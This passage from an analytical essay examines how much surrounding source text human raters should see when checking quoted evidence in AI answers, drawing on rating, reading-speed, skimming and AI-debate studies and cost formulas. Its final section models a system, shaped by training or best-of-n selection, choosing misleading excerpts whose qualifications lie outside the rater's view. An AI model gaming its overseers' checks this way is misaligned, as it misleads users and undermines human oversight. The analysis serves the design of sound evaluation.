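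The later *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) separates how much text raters see from how much they judge at once. In the first phase, five translators judged single sentences and then full texts, giving one verdict per text. They rated errors as easier to spot in single sentences (5.2 against 4.4 on a six-point scale) and said they would have preferred sentence pairs or paragraphs to whole documents. In the second phase, eight translators scored one sentence at a time, either in random order or with the full text available. This time they found errors easier to spot with the full text (5.12 against 4.5).

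These are translators' impressions of their own work, from two small groups, and people can feel thorough while missing things. Still, an evidence screen can copy the combination in the second phase by asking about one claim while keeping the surrounding text in view. But Kim and colleagues found that a similar form failed to detect inconsistencies. Raters seem comfortable with the arrangement, and whether it catches qualifications depends on what the question lets them report.

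### Dialogue turns and abusive comments

In both experiments outside translation, raters were more lenient when they saw less. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers whether replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations were relevant to the user's request and how useful they were. Workers saw all, part or none of the earlier conversation, and those who saw none gave more positive ratings on both questions. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers gave replies the benefit of the doubt because they had no grounds for marking them down. GopherCite's raters were in a similar position when a quotation was trimmed, so they were plausibly lenient too, though nobody has tested this.

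Raters agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the conversation, with kappa rising from 0.53 to 0.61 and then 0.70. On usefulness, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 when they saw part of the conversation but fell to 0.56 when they saw all of it. When judging usefulness, they also saw the user's next message, which could conflict with something said much earlier.

The researchers then replaced the full conversation with the user's first statement of what they wanted, which a simple rule identified from phrases such as "looking for". Workers saw only that line beside the reply. Agreement was 0.75 on relevance and 0.71 on usefulness, higher than with the entire conversation.

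Agreement between raters is a poor measure of accuracy here. Three raters who see only "Collisions fell by a third in the first year" will probably all choose the same label, and it will be wrong. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the actual users, so they could not tell which amount of context gave the right labels.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. "Great argument!" looks like praise unless the rater can see that it replies to an insult. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it.

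Two groups of raters would disagree on a few comments even if both saw the same thing, and the researchers had no second group without context to show how many. In a larger comparison, workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it. Context again made raters harsher overall, though it also kept some harmless comments from being labelled toxic.

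When Pavlopoulos and colleagues displayed more of the preceding comments in the pilot, workers tended to ignore the context altogether. The researchers then displayed only one earlier comment and asked whether it was less toxic than the one being judged, more toxic, or equally toxic, a question workers couldn't answer without reading it. They published no figures for the pilot, so we can't use it to plot r(w), but it is the nearest thing to evidence that the noticing rate can fall as the window grows.

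Low base rates may be part of the reason. If context changes the label for about one comment in twenty, a worker who reads all of it will usually find that it made no difference, and may stop reading it. In most of the counts given earlier, quotations are taken out of context less often than that, so raters of quoted evidence would have even less reason to keep reading.

### How much text readers ask for

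People often want more text around an answer, but that doesn't mean they need it to judge the answer correctly. Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003), in *What Makes a Good Answer?*, tested 32 students on a question-answering system with four displays: the exact answer, the answer in its sentence, in its paragraph, or in the full document. Students liked the paragraph most and the exact answer least. They complained that the sentence added little, since it might read only "he was born on March 14, 1879".

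Every answer in the experiment came from an encyclopedia and was correct. Students had no wrong answers to accept, so the experiment can't show which display lowers the false positive rate. The students' preferences also had more to do with convenience, such as finding out who "he" is, than with catching a source that retracts its claim.

In one phase, each question began with the bare answer, and students could click for the sentence, then the paragraph, then the document, before accepting or rejecting the answer. Lin and colleagues randomly labeled the source as trusted, biased or unknown. When the source was labeled biased or unknown, students on average went at least as far as the paragraph. When it was labeled trusted, they stopped sooner and accepted nearly 98% of the answers, compared with about 90% for the others. All the rejected answers were correct, so suspicion made students read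 more but also reject more correct answers.

If raters of quoted evidence behave like these students, the kind of reassurance GopherCite's raters received lowers r(w) in any window wide enough to need reading. It would be safer to tell raters that the quoted words are accurate but the surrounding text may change their meaning.

Students did read the longer text when it was useful. In a second phase, they answered sets of related questions. Those shown the full document typed fewer than half as many queries as those shown only the answer, because they found the other answers in the text.

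### Negations, hedges and attributions

For negations, the main choice is between a sentence and a paragraph. A sentence window is enough when the chooser has cut a "not" out of the quoted sentence, and a rater can hardly overlook it there. The collision claim needs a paragraph window, which shows the nearby correction. That correction directly contradicts the answer, so of the three losses, raters are most likely to act on this one. They won't always do so, because even in passages of only ten sentences, NIST's assessors sometimes overlooked relevant text. A section window adds more distant corrections, but if raters behave like the workers in the toxicity pilot, some will then stop reading the nearby text too.

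The rating form can make a negation easier to report. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators judged statements against whole web documents and could answer that a citation both supports and refutes the statement. That option fits the collision paragraph. A rater who can choose only "supported" or "not supported" has to decide which of the two sentences on the screen counts.

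Hedges are often in the quoted sentence, so raters who see only that sentence will still see many of them. They can easily spot "It is possible that", but they may not treat it as a reason to reject the claim "The new lamps slowed traffic" when the quoted sentence is plainly about the lamps and the traffic. The Korean results seem most relevant here, because a rater can notice that the claim is stronger than the evidence and have nowhere to record it. Showing the whole paragraph or section would not fix that.

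A direct question might help raters catch overstatement. The annotators in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* see the cited passage with two versions of a claim, one as strong as the evidence allows and one stronger, and record the type and severity of the overstatement. The form is pre-filled with suggested answers, so the results can't show how many overstatements people would spot unaided. But asking "Does the source say this as firmly as the answer does?" adds little work and is possible with any amount of context. The question matters more when raters see a wider window, where the hedge may be a remark about preliminary data three sentences before the excerpt. If the hedge is in a methods section ten pages away, even raters with the whole source will probably miss it unless something directs them to it.

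Attributions are the hardest to match to a window size, because they can be at almost any distance from the excerpt. For the payback claim, even a rater with the section window has to connect a remark in one paragraph with a confident statement in the next, and nothing in the second paragraph refers back to the first. This resembles the clashes between segments that translators could see when asked but did not mark when scoring. Raters will probably notice such attributions less often than negations at the same distance, but a rating question that asks whose claim it is should help.

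The film conversations suggest another display for attributions: the paragraph, plus the section heading and the sentence that introduces the speaker. On Harbour Road, that would put the council's disclaimer directly above the payback claim and leave out the rest of the section. Raters would get most of the section's benefit for checking attributions while reading little more than a paragraph. But if someone picks the wrong introductory sentence, raters won't see the disclaimer, which a plain section window would still show.

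## What each window costs in reading time

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Textbooks often give 300. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, which gives these times for windows of typical length:

| Window | Words | Time at 238 words a minute | Range for most adults |
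|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 25 | 6 seconds | 5 to 9 seconds |
| Paragraph | 120 | 30 seconds | 24 to 41 seconds |
| Section | 800 | 3 min 22 s | 2 min 40 s to 4 min 34 s |
| Whole source | 5,000 | 21 minutes | 17 to 29 minutes |

Raters probably need longer than this. Most participants were university students, and in one study that also tested people from outside the university, students read 248 words a minute and non-students read 218. Brysbaert also excluded studies of proofreading and of reading to memorise facts, because he wanted to measure the speed of ordinary reading.

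Some old speed tests he describes are closer to a rater's work. Readers had to find and mark the word that spoiled the meaning of each short paragraph. Students read easy paragraphs at 309 words a minute. On college-level text, they read 212 words a minute on one test. On another, they read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 154 words a minute, the section in the table takes more than five minutes to read. These readers also had an advantage over raters because they knew that every paragraph contained a fault.

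Raters can also scan the section for particular words instead of reading it. Brysbaert cites one estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, at which the section would take about 74 seconds. But scanning works only if the rater knows which words to look for. A rater who scanned the Harbour Road report for "according to" would miss the council's disclaimer, which doesn't use that phrase.

### Why context slowed one group of raters and sped up another

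The two translation experiments that timed their raters seem to contradict each other. Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that a batch of 200 segments took 1 hour 6 minutes in 2019, when raters saw one segment at a time, and 1 hour 51 minutes in 2020, or 68% longer, when they saw the whole document. Kim and colleagues timed their ten translators in three displays and found the opposite. A segment took 76 seconds when shown alone, 61 in its real document and 56 in a mixed one.

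The 68% figure is for the whole batch, while the time to score a single segment rose by 47%, from 16 to 24 seconds. Part of the difference may be reading time that the segment timer didn't record, since raters in 2020 could read ahead before opening the first segment.

The results probably differ in direction because the teams compared the full document with different things. In 2019, raters saw the segments in their original order, so they had already read the earlier ones and remembered much of the context. The 2020 page let raters read ahead and look back, which took extra time. When Kim and colleagues' raters saw a segment alone, they had to work out who "he" was or what kind of text they were reading, which they could do quickly with the surrounding document.

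The timings within documents fit this account. In 2020 raters spent 66% longer on the first three segments of a document than in 2019, but only 20% longer on the last three. They seem to have read ahead at the start and then used what they had read. The time also rose more for long documents, by 74% for those with more than 20 segments compared with 37% for those with fewer than 10.

Other differences could contribute. The 2019 and 2020 raters were not randomly assigned to a display, and Kim and colleagues' raters had to mark errors as well as give a score, so reading took up a smaller share of their time. Faster ratings also aren't necessarily better. The raters were fastest with fiction in mixed documents, at 41 seconds a segment, against 53 in real documents and 67 for segments alone. Carefully comparing the clashing segments in mixed documents should have slowed them down. Kim and colleagues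 suggest that raters used context as a shortcut instead of evaluating it.

Raters of quoted evidence often get neither kind of saving. A typical task pairs one claim with one excerpt from a source the rater has never seen, and the next task uses a different source. Each verdict then takes the full reading time, so the table above is a better guide than either translation experiment.

A designer can reduce the reading time per claim by grouping claims that cite the same source. If six claims cite one 800-word section, reading it once takes about 34 seconds per claim, close to the time needed to read a new paragraph for each one. This works only if raters remember the section well enough to apply it to the sixth claim, and an early impression of the source could influence all six verdicts.

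### How the answer's wording affects checking time

Raters also have to match the answer to the source, which can take longer than reading it. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge and colleagues measured "time to verify", the time a person needs to decide whether the cited sources support everything in one sentence of an answer. The timer started when the annotator moved on from the screen of questions about the whole answer, and stopped when they submitted their verdict on the sentence.

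Because some people read faster than others, the researchers divided each annotator's times by that annotator's average for answers made of direct quotations. No annotator checked answers to the same query from more than one system, so nobody could save time by recognising a source. The annotators knew they were being timed but had instructions not to rush.

Rewording the quotations raised verification time by more than 40%, even though annotators checked against snippets of the same length. An annotator checking a direct quotation can find the same words in the source and then judge whether the context changes their meaning. Checking a paraphrase also requires deciding whether the new words mean the same thing as the original.

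Sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long to check as direct quotations. Much of the extra time may have gone to reading, since those sentences had 3.14 citations on average, compared with 1.19 for quoted ones, giving the annotator up to 2.6 times as much source text to look through. Paraphrased sentences had 1.33 citations, only 12% more than quoted ones, so extra text explains little of the 40% increase in their checking time. Google Gemini's sentences had just one citation each and still took longer to check than sentences in the paraphrased answers or the concise rewrites. Unsupported sentences take longer to judge, but they were not the main cause of the increase, because checking time also rose among fully supported sentences.

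The annotators' pay suggests that they didn't read every snippet in full. Worledge and colleagues paid $2.55 for a batch of five answers, based on $16 an hour, which allows just under two minutes per answer. A 170-word snippet takes 43 seconds to read. Answers made of direct quotations contained about three on average, so reading a separate snippet for each would have used up the two minutes before the annotator answered any questions. Some quotations shared a snippet, and the batch price was only an estimate of the work involved. Still, annotators who kept to that pace probably read around the highlighted words and skipped the rest. If so, time per judgment rises more slowly than window size, but the noticing rate falls.

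A team that wants to use a paragraph window could therefore start by requiring direct quotations. Raters would spend less time matching words, which would leave more time for reading context without increasing the total.

### What search results add

Search engine designers also have to choose how many lines of each page to show in a list of results. Trip Database's blog post *eye tracking in msn search* (2007) gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which longer snippets made people faster and more accurate when they were looking for information, though they also had to scroll more.

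On phones, by contrast, *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search* (2017) reports that people took longer with long snippets and were no more accurate on this kind of task. It recommends two to three lines. Sachse (2019), in *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search*, compared one, three and five lines. One line gave people too little information. Five lines worked better than three when people wanted a particular website, but worse when they wanted information.

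A searcher reads a snippet to decide whether to open the page, so a longer snippet can save time overall by preventing a wasted click. A wider window might save time in the same way for raters who can open the source. GopherCite's raters could not open anything, so extra text would not have saved them a later step. Scrolling takes time in either case. A 120-word paragraph fits beside the claim on most screens, but an 800-word section usually doesn't, and a rater who has scrolled to the end of it may no longer see the claim. None of these experiments counted missed qualifications, so they help estimate time but not r(w).

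### Errors caught per rater-hour

Reach, noticing and time can now go into one formula. Let b be the share of quotations that are out of context, and t(w) the seconds a rater spends on one judgment with window w. Then:

errors caught per hour = b × F(w) × r(w) × 3600 / t(w)

I assume that b is 5% and that t(w) is 45 seconds to read the question and answer, think, and click, plus the time to read the window at 238 words a minute. The values of F and r below are invented, as they were in the earlier examples, but these are more generous.

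| Window | F(w) | r(w) | Seconds per judgment | Share of errors caught | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.95 | 51 | 47.5% | 1.7 |
| Paragraph | 0.80 | 0.90 | 75 | 72% | 1.7 |
| Section | 0.95 | 0.60 | 247 | 57% | 0.4 |

Raters catch the same number of errors per hour with the sentence and paragraph windows, because the paragraph window lets them catch about 50% more errors but takes about 50% longer to read. The section window takes more than three times as long as the paragraph window, and at these noticing rates raters also catch fewer errors with it. A 5,000-word source would take even longer, and even a rater who noticed every qualification in it would catch only one error in about seven hours.

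The tie depends on how long the fixed part of each judgment takes and how fast raters read. If the fixed part takes 20 seconds instead of 45, as it might with a single yes-or-no question, raters catch 3.3 errors an hour with the sentence window and 2.6 with the paragraph window. The two windows are level at about 40 seconds. Beyond that, raters catch more with the paragraph window, because the extra reading is a smaller share of the total time. Slower reading favours the sentence window. At 154 words a minute, raters catch 1.6 errors an hour with it and 1.4 with the paragraph window.

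Reach matters at least as much. With the reach and noticing rates from the earlier example of 40 quotations, raters catch 1.1 errors an hour with the paragraph window and 0.8 with the sentence window. A team that hasn't measured F(w) for its own system therefore can't tell which of these two windows is more efficient. The section window is the least efficient in all of these versions.

Errors caught per hour is the right measure when a team has more answers than its raters can judge and wants to find as many bad ones as possible, but not when it will use every label. With the values in the table, raters could judge about 7,000 answers in 100 hours with a sentence window or 4,800 with a paragraph window, and would catch roughly 170 errors either way. But they would miss 26 out-of-context quotations per 1,000 answers with the sentence window, compared with 14 with the paragraph window.

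### How the choice depends on the error rate and the cost of a miss

Changing b doesn't change which window catches the most errors per hour, because b multiplies every row equally. It does change whether the extra reading is worth paying for. If each missed error costs L dollars, the expected cost of one judgment is:

cost = hourly wage × t(w) / 3600 + b × (1 − F(w) × r(w)) × L

Showing raters a paragraph instead of a sentence adds 24 seconds to each judgment, or about 11 cents at the $16 an hour that Worledge and colleagues paid. If b is 5%, raters catch about 12 more errors per 1,000 judgments with the wider window, so it saves money when a missed error costs more than about $9.

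| Share of quotations out of context | Cost of a missed error above which a paragraph beats a sentence |
|---|---|
| 5% | $9 |
| 1% | $43 |
| 0.2% | $217 |

The last row uses the error rate Worledge and colleagues found for direct quotations. At that rate, a rater with either window would catch about one error every 15 hours. Few teams would then pay for a paragraph window on every casual web query, but a team checking medical or legal answers might well do so. Hiring professional raters at the $40 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their translators would make each dollar figure two and a half times as high.

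At the noticing rates in the table, the section window costs more than the paragraph and catches fewer errors, so no value of L justifies it. For the section to catch more, raters would have to notice at least 76% of the qualifications in it. If they noticed 80%, the section would catch 76% of errors instead of the paragraph's 72%, for an extra 76 cents per judgment. At b = 5%, that would be worth paying only if a missed error cost more than about $380, and at b = 0.2%, only if it cost more than about $9,500.

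L is hard to estimate for training data, because one missed error in a reward model's training data may affect many answers that no rater ever sees, while a missed error in ratings used to measure a system only shifts the score slightly. A team that can't estimate L can still use the thresholds by asking whether a miss could plausibly cost more than $9 or $217.

The formulas don't count good answers that raters wrongly reject. When b is 5%, 950 of every 1,000 answers are good. If the wider window made raters reject one percentage point more of these, they would wrongly reject between nine and ten more good answers while catching the 12 extra errors. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, suspicious students read further and rejected more correct answers, which suggests this could happen.

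The formulas also leave out errors that a rater can often see from a single sentence, such as the keyword matches that account for most of the citation errors in GPT-4's answers from memory. If a system makes many such errors and takes few quotations out of context, raters catch more errors per hour with a short window, because they get through about 70 answers an hour instead of 48.

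## Setting a time limit: what timed judging experiments found

A rater who runs out of time effectively has less context than the screen shows. In the earlier cost example, raters need 45 seconds for everything except reading the source. A 90-second limit leaves them 45 seconds to read, which is enough for a 120-word paragraph but covers less than a quarter of an 800-word section. They have to skim, search or ignore the rest.

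### Ninety seconds to search a story

The closest experiments come from research on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two sides argue for different answers and a judge who hasn't read the source chooses between them. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words from a draft of QuALITY and reduced each question's options to the right answer and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories, argued for their assigned answers in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three snippets as evidence, each up to 250 characters (about 40 words). Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

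The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They read the question and both answers with no time limit, then started a 90-second timer that revealed the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to those words and highlighted them. When the time ran out, everything but the question and answers disappeared, and workers had 30 seconds to choose.

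The researchers had picked each wrong answer for one or both of two reasons. Either it had fooled most people in QuALITY's speed test, or most people who had read the whole text had named it the best wrong option. Accuracy differed somewhat between these groups of questions:

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
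| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Named by full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Median time, all questions | 69 seconds | 54 seconds | 57 seconds |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points and saved about 15 seconds. Accuracy was slightly lower in all three groups when the arguments were added. Even with snippets, the workers were wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

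The snippets probably helped by showing workers where to look in a story they had no time to read. This is a reason to display a short excerpt with a link to its place in the source. But Parrish and colleagues did not report how often workers clicked, so workers may have relied on the snippets without reading around them. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they hadn't.

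Each additional snippet made workers 2.8 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, or 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a writer with a good case can find more evidence. But a hurried rater may treat three snippets as stronger than one without checking any of them. A team that compares answers should therefore give each answer the same number of snippets.

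Before the main experiment, the researchers tried other limits on a smaller pool of workers. They began with 60 seconds, and several people said they couldn't read the arguments in time. In the second round the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions, and in the third they split the questions between 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed. Extra time helped most clearly when workers had only the story, and workers generally did slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90.

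Time may still matter. All three limits are far shorter than the 20 minutes or so that such a story takes to read, so another half minute allowed only a little more searching. Parrish and colleagues raise the possibility that 120 seconds was still too short. An extra half minute could make much more difference with a paragraph window, because a paragraph takes about that long to read.

### Five minutes and the option to abstain

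Later the same year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) allowed five minutes per judgment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. The judges saw the story and snippets, with or without the arguments, and gave a verdict. Those who had seen the arguments then saw a counter-argument to each side, and everyone judged again. This time the judges could abstain.

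On the first judgment, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. After the counter-arguments, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The extra time seems to have improved accuracy modestly at most. Without arguments, judges abstained on 8% of questions. If they had guessed on those and got half right, their accuracy would have been about 79%, compared with about 73% for the Mechanical Turk workers who had snippets and 90 seconds. The judges had more than three times as long, and some of the roughly six-point gain must be due to the selection of better judges.

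Judges were also more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said that they avoided abstaining because they didn't want to seem indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses. At first, abstaining paid best unless a judge was at least 60% sure of an answer. Under the new bonuses, the threshold was 75%. These are the first judgments under each scheme:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
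|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets, 75% threshold | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Snippets and arguments, 60% threshold | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets and arguments, 75% threshold | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

With snippets alone, the higher threshold removed 3.4 percentage points of wrong verdicts and 11.5 of right ones. The share of wrong verdicts among those given hardly changed (18.6% before, 17.8% after), so judges were apparently poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Abstaining worked better for judges who saw arguments, whose share of wrong verdicts fell from 21.9% to 18.0%. The new bonuses came in a later round, so practice could explain part of either change.

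A "can't tell" button would therefore lower the false positive rate, but it would also greatly reduce the number of usable labels. It may not help much with out-of-context quotations, since a rater who has missed a correction has no reason to feel unsure.

Neither debate experiment tested how much context to show, because the researchers never varied the amount of text displayed around a snippet. They varied whether judges saw snippets in the first study and whether judges saw arguments in both. Every judge could open the whole story. People chose the snippets, and a trained model might choose differently. In a sample of arguments from the second study, the researchers found that writers defending a plainly false answer sometimes took facts out of context or lied, but they did not count these cases or check whether judges noticed them.

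### When a shorter limit did no harm

People had even less time in QuALITY's speed test. Pang and colleagues report that they got 48.2% right in 45 seconds, where guessing would give 25%. The same people scored 83.8% on check questions designed to be answerable by a quick search, such as who spoke a certain line.

Timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The questions probably weren't getting easier, because their writers earned a bonus for each valid question that most timed readers got wrong. The researchers removed inaccurate workers, which would have raised the later scores, but they think people also found better ways to search. Searching is less helpful for finding qualifications that a quote leaves out, because raters rarely know which words to search for.

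Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) make the best-known case for short time limits in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*. They asked crowdworkers in the US and India whether news articles were relevant to a search topic, and found that time limits improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in more detail, and the benefit looks less certain there.

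With no time limit, the median judgment took about 13 seconds, and the slowest ones (more than about 50 seconds) agreed less with the labels of earlier assessors. Some of those workers may have been doing something else. Majority verdicts had an average kappa of 0.50 in the US and 0.47 in India. When workers had at most 15 seconds to judge the same articles, kappa was 0.49 in the US and 0.50 in India. The limit saved time and left quality about the same on these labels.

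Results improved more clearly when workers had to view each article for a fixed time and could not answer early. At 30 seconds, kappa was 0.61 in the US and 0.50 in India. The benefit may therefore have come from preventing hasty answers as much as from cutting off slow ones. The best time is uncertain because the US figures rise and fall, from 0.60 at 21.5 seconds to 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5. The researchers also kept the total cost constant by collecting fewer judgments per article at longer times, so the number of workers changed along with the time.

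Relevance is easier to judge quickly than support. A few sentences from almost anywhere in an article usually show whether it is about carbon monoxide poisoning, but a correction to a quoted figure may appear in only one sentence. Even for relevance, agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, and Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better. The 30-second figure is therefore a poor guide for checking medical quotations. But a minimum display time, long enough to read the paragraph once, would be worth piloting.

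### What hurried readers skip

Skimming can work well for getting the gist of a text. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave 32 students articles adapted from *Scientific American*. Each article was just over 3,000 words long, and students had a little over five minutes for each, so finishing one would have meant reading 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one whole article and read half of another at normal speed, then judged whether statements agreed with the text.

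After skimming, students did better on statements that other readers had rated important to the article's overall meaning. They did not do reliably better on minor details or on statements that required an inference from the text. One inference was that the similar rates of attention-deficit disorder in identical twins "do not seem to be purely due to" their environment, and the false version said that they "are purely due to" it. To reject the false version, a reader has to remember both the negation and the hedge.

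This suggests that a rater with a fixed time limit may catch no more details by skimming a wide window than by reading half of it properly. The evidence is only suggestive, because a study of 32 people can easily miss a small difference, and the students answered from memory, while a rater can still see the text.

The skimmers also answered "True" more often, whether the statement was true or false. If raters react the same way, a tight limit will make them approve more bad answers as well as more good ones. Duggan and Payne did not find this difference in their second experiment, in which the comparison group read half of every paragraph.

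That second experiment tracked readers' eyes. Skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of a page. Duggan and Payne think skimmers read a paragraph until they stop learning much from it, then jump to the next one. The Harbour Road correction is in the last sentence of its paragraph, where such a reader is least likely to look.

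Skimmers don't always favour beginnings. *One page of text*, another eye-tracking study, found that people who skimmed a single page covered it thinly but evenly. Duggan and Payne's readers may have been more selective because they had a deadline and an 11-page document. If so, raters in a hurry might skim all of a short paragraph but skip the ends of paragraphs in a long section.

Skimmers can also pick out important information. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, a further analysis of the same eye movements, Duggan and Payne found that readers directed attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result. *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* describes earlier research in which skimming harmed comprehension of unimportant information more than important information. But the information that matters most to an article may not be what the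 rater needs. A remark that a figure is provisional can be a minor detail of a council report and still decide whether an answer is supported.

*Reading and skimming clinical information* (Soltan, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of fourth-year medical students. The students read short patient descriptions at 202 words a minute when told to read carefully and 471 when told to skim. In a separate experiment, 20 students read single sentences that were medically right or wrong. When they read carefully, they spent longer rereading the wrong ones (2.1 seconds against 1.7). When they skimmed, the difference was under a tenth of a second and not statistically significant.

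The students were told to skim but had no deadline, and they weren't asked to find errors, so they may have noticed some without slowing down. Still, they had the medical knowledge to object and apparently used it less when skimming. A rater usually knows less about the subject and has to connect two sentences in the source instead of comparing one with a textbook.

Time pressure can also remove most of the benefit of having evidence. Allen and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions in which a medical search system improved accuracy by 32% when time pressure was low but by only 6% when it was higher.

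### Setting a limit from pilot times

The second debate study is a useful model because it based its time limit on how long judges took in a pilot. The pilot judges first saw the snippets, with or without arguments, and then any counter-arguments, with no time limit on either step. They then had up to five minutes with the story. The 16 best judges took a median of 73, 56 and 117 seconds for the three steps. Three quarters of their first judgments took 101 seconds or less, and three quarters of their judgments with the story took 195 seconds or less. The researchers rounded the sum of those two figures, 296 seconds, to five minutes.

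A team rating quotations can do much the same. It should run the pilot with the real form and window, and include some quotations it already knows are out of context. It should then base the limit on the times of raters who catch a good share of those quotations. Otherwise, raters who approve everything in 20 seconds will lower the limit.

Each context window needs its own pilot to set the time limit. If a team gives raters 90 seconds for both a sentence and a section, it will mostly learn that 90 seconds is too short for a section. Long or technical sources may also need a separate limit.

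A cautious limit is the time within which careful raters finish 95% of their judgments. The 75% mark for the whole task would cut off one judgment in four, likely including the answers with the most to check. A generous limit costs little as long as raters can submit early. Suppose a tenth of judgments run past 90 seconds, and a longer limit lets those continue for another 30 seconds on average. The average judgment then takes three seconds longer, which at $16 an hour adds just over a cent per judgment.

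The team should repeat the pilot after a few weeks, because experienced raters may need less time than beginners, or may have learned shortcuts that let them skip the context. QuALITY's timed readers were much more accurate in the last round than in the first.

### Signs that a limit is too short

Many verdicts arriving in the last few seconds are a clear sign that the time limit may be too short. In Maddalena's experiments, the typical worker with a three- or seven-second limit answered only after the article had disappeared. Complaints are also a warning sign, as are blank answers and abstentions concentrated on the longest sources.

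But raters who finish early may still have too little time. Most workers in the first debate study submitted before the 90 seconds were up, although they had read only a fraction of the story. People who know they can't read everything may settle for the first plausible evidence they find.

The raters' errors are more informative. If raters catch a correction placed just after the excerpt but miss a similar one at the end of the paragraph, they are probably not reading to the end. If they approve more answers with the time limit than without it, and the extra approvals include quotations known to be out of context, they are approving answers when they don't have time to resolve their doubts.

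The surest way to check a time limit is to assign the same answers at random to raters with different limits. One group should have no limit, because two limits can give similar results when both are too short. In the debate pilot, doubling the time from 60 to 120 seconds barely changed accuracy. Yet individual QuALITY readers with no limit matched the answer key 91.2% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those who had 45 seconds. The untimed readers' answers helped set the key, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

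## How the choice of excerpts adapts to a longer window

Measuring F(w) shows where the missing qualifications are for the quotations a system currently chooses. If raters' verdicts also train the system, training can shift it toward quotations whose qualifications are outside the window, because raters approve a misleading quotation more often when they can't see its qualification. A team that widens the window may therefore catch many errors in the first weeks and fewer later, when the qualifications missing from the remaining errors are further away.

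Suppose a system keeps giving answers that favour the Harbour Road lighting scheme. Raters with a paragraph window would accept only one of the three misleading excerpts in that example, the payback claim. If the system tries all three, the reward model gives that excerpt the highest score, and training makes excerpts like it more common. This can happen without the system planning to deceive anyone. Selection can also happen without training, when software drafts several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

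### One candidate or ten

Suppose the system is backing a false claim and can choose from m excerpts that each seem to support the claim when read alone. Each excerpt has one qualification somewhere in the source, which falls inside a window of length w with probability F(w), independently of the others. The system is given w and picks an excerpt whose qualification falls outside the window if there is one.

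1. All m qualifications fall inside the window with probability F(w) multiplied by itself m times, or F(w)^m.
2. Otherwise, at least one excerpt has its qualification off the screen. The chooser submits that one, and the rater has nothing to notice.
3. If all the qualifications are inside, the chooser has to submit an excerpt whose qualification is on the screen, and the rater notices it with probability r(w).

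The rater catches the misleading excerpt only in the last case, so:

chance of getting through = 1 − F(w)^m × r(w)

With the invented reach and noticing rates from the errors-per-hour comparison, the chances are:

| Candidates (m) | Sentence | Paragraph | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 28% | 43% |
| 2 | 76% | 42% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 54% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 64% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 87% |

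With only one candidate excerpt, there is no selection, so the formula reduces to the earlier one for accidental errors. In that case, the paragraph window is clearly better than the section window. With three or more candidates, the section window is better, and with ten it is much better. This is because noticing enters the formula only once, regardless of the number of candidates, while any shortfall in reach compounds with each extra candidate.

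A whole-source window includes every qualification in the source. If raters noticed only 30% of them, 70% of misleading excerpts would get through, however many candidates the chooser had. That is a poor result, but with 14 or more candidates, the section window would let even more through.

The percentages apply only when the system is backing a false claim, so they are not the share of all answers that mislead. m counts only excerpts that appear to support the claim, and a source with 250 sentences may contain two or three. A system has more to choose from if it searches ten web pages or can adjust the claim to suit the quotation.

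### How far the assumptions hold

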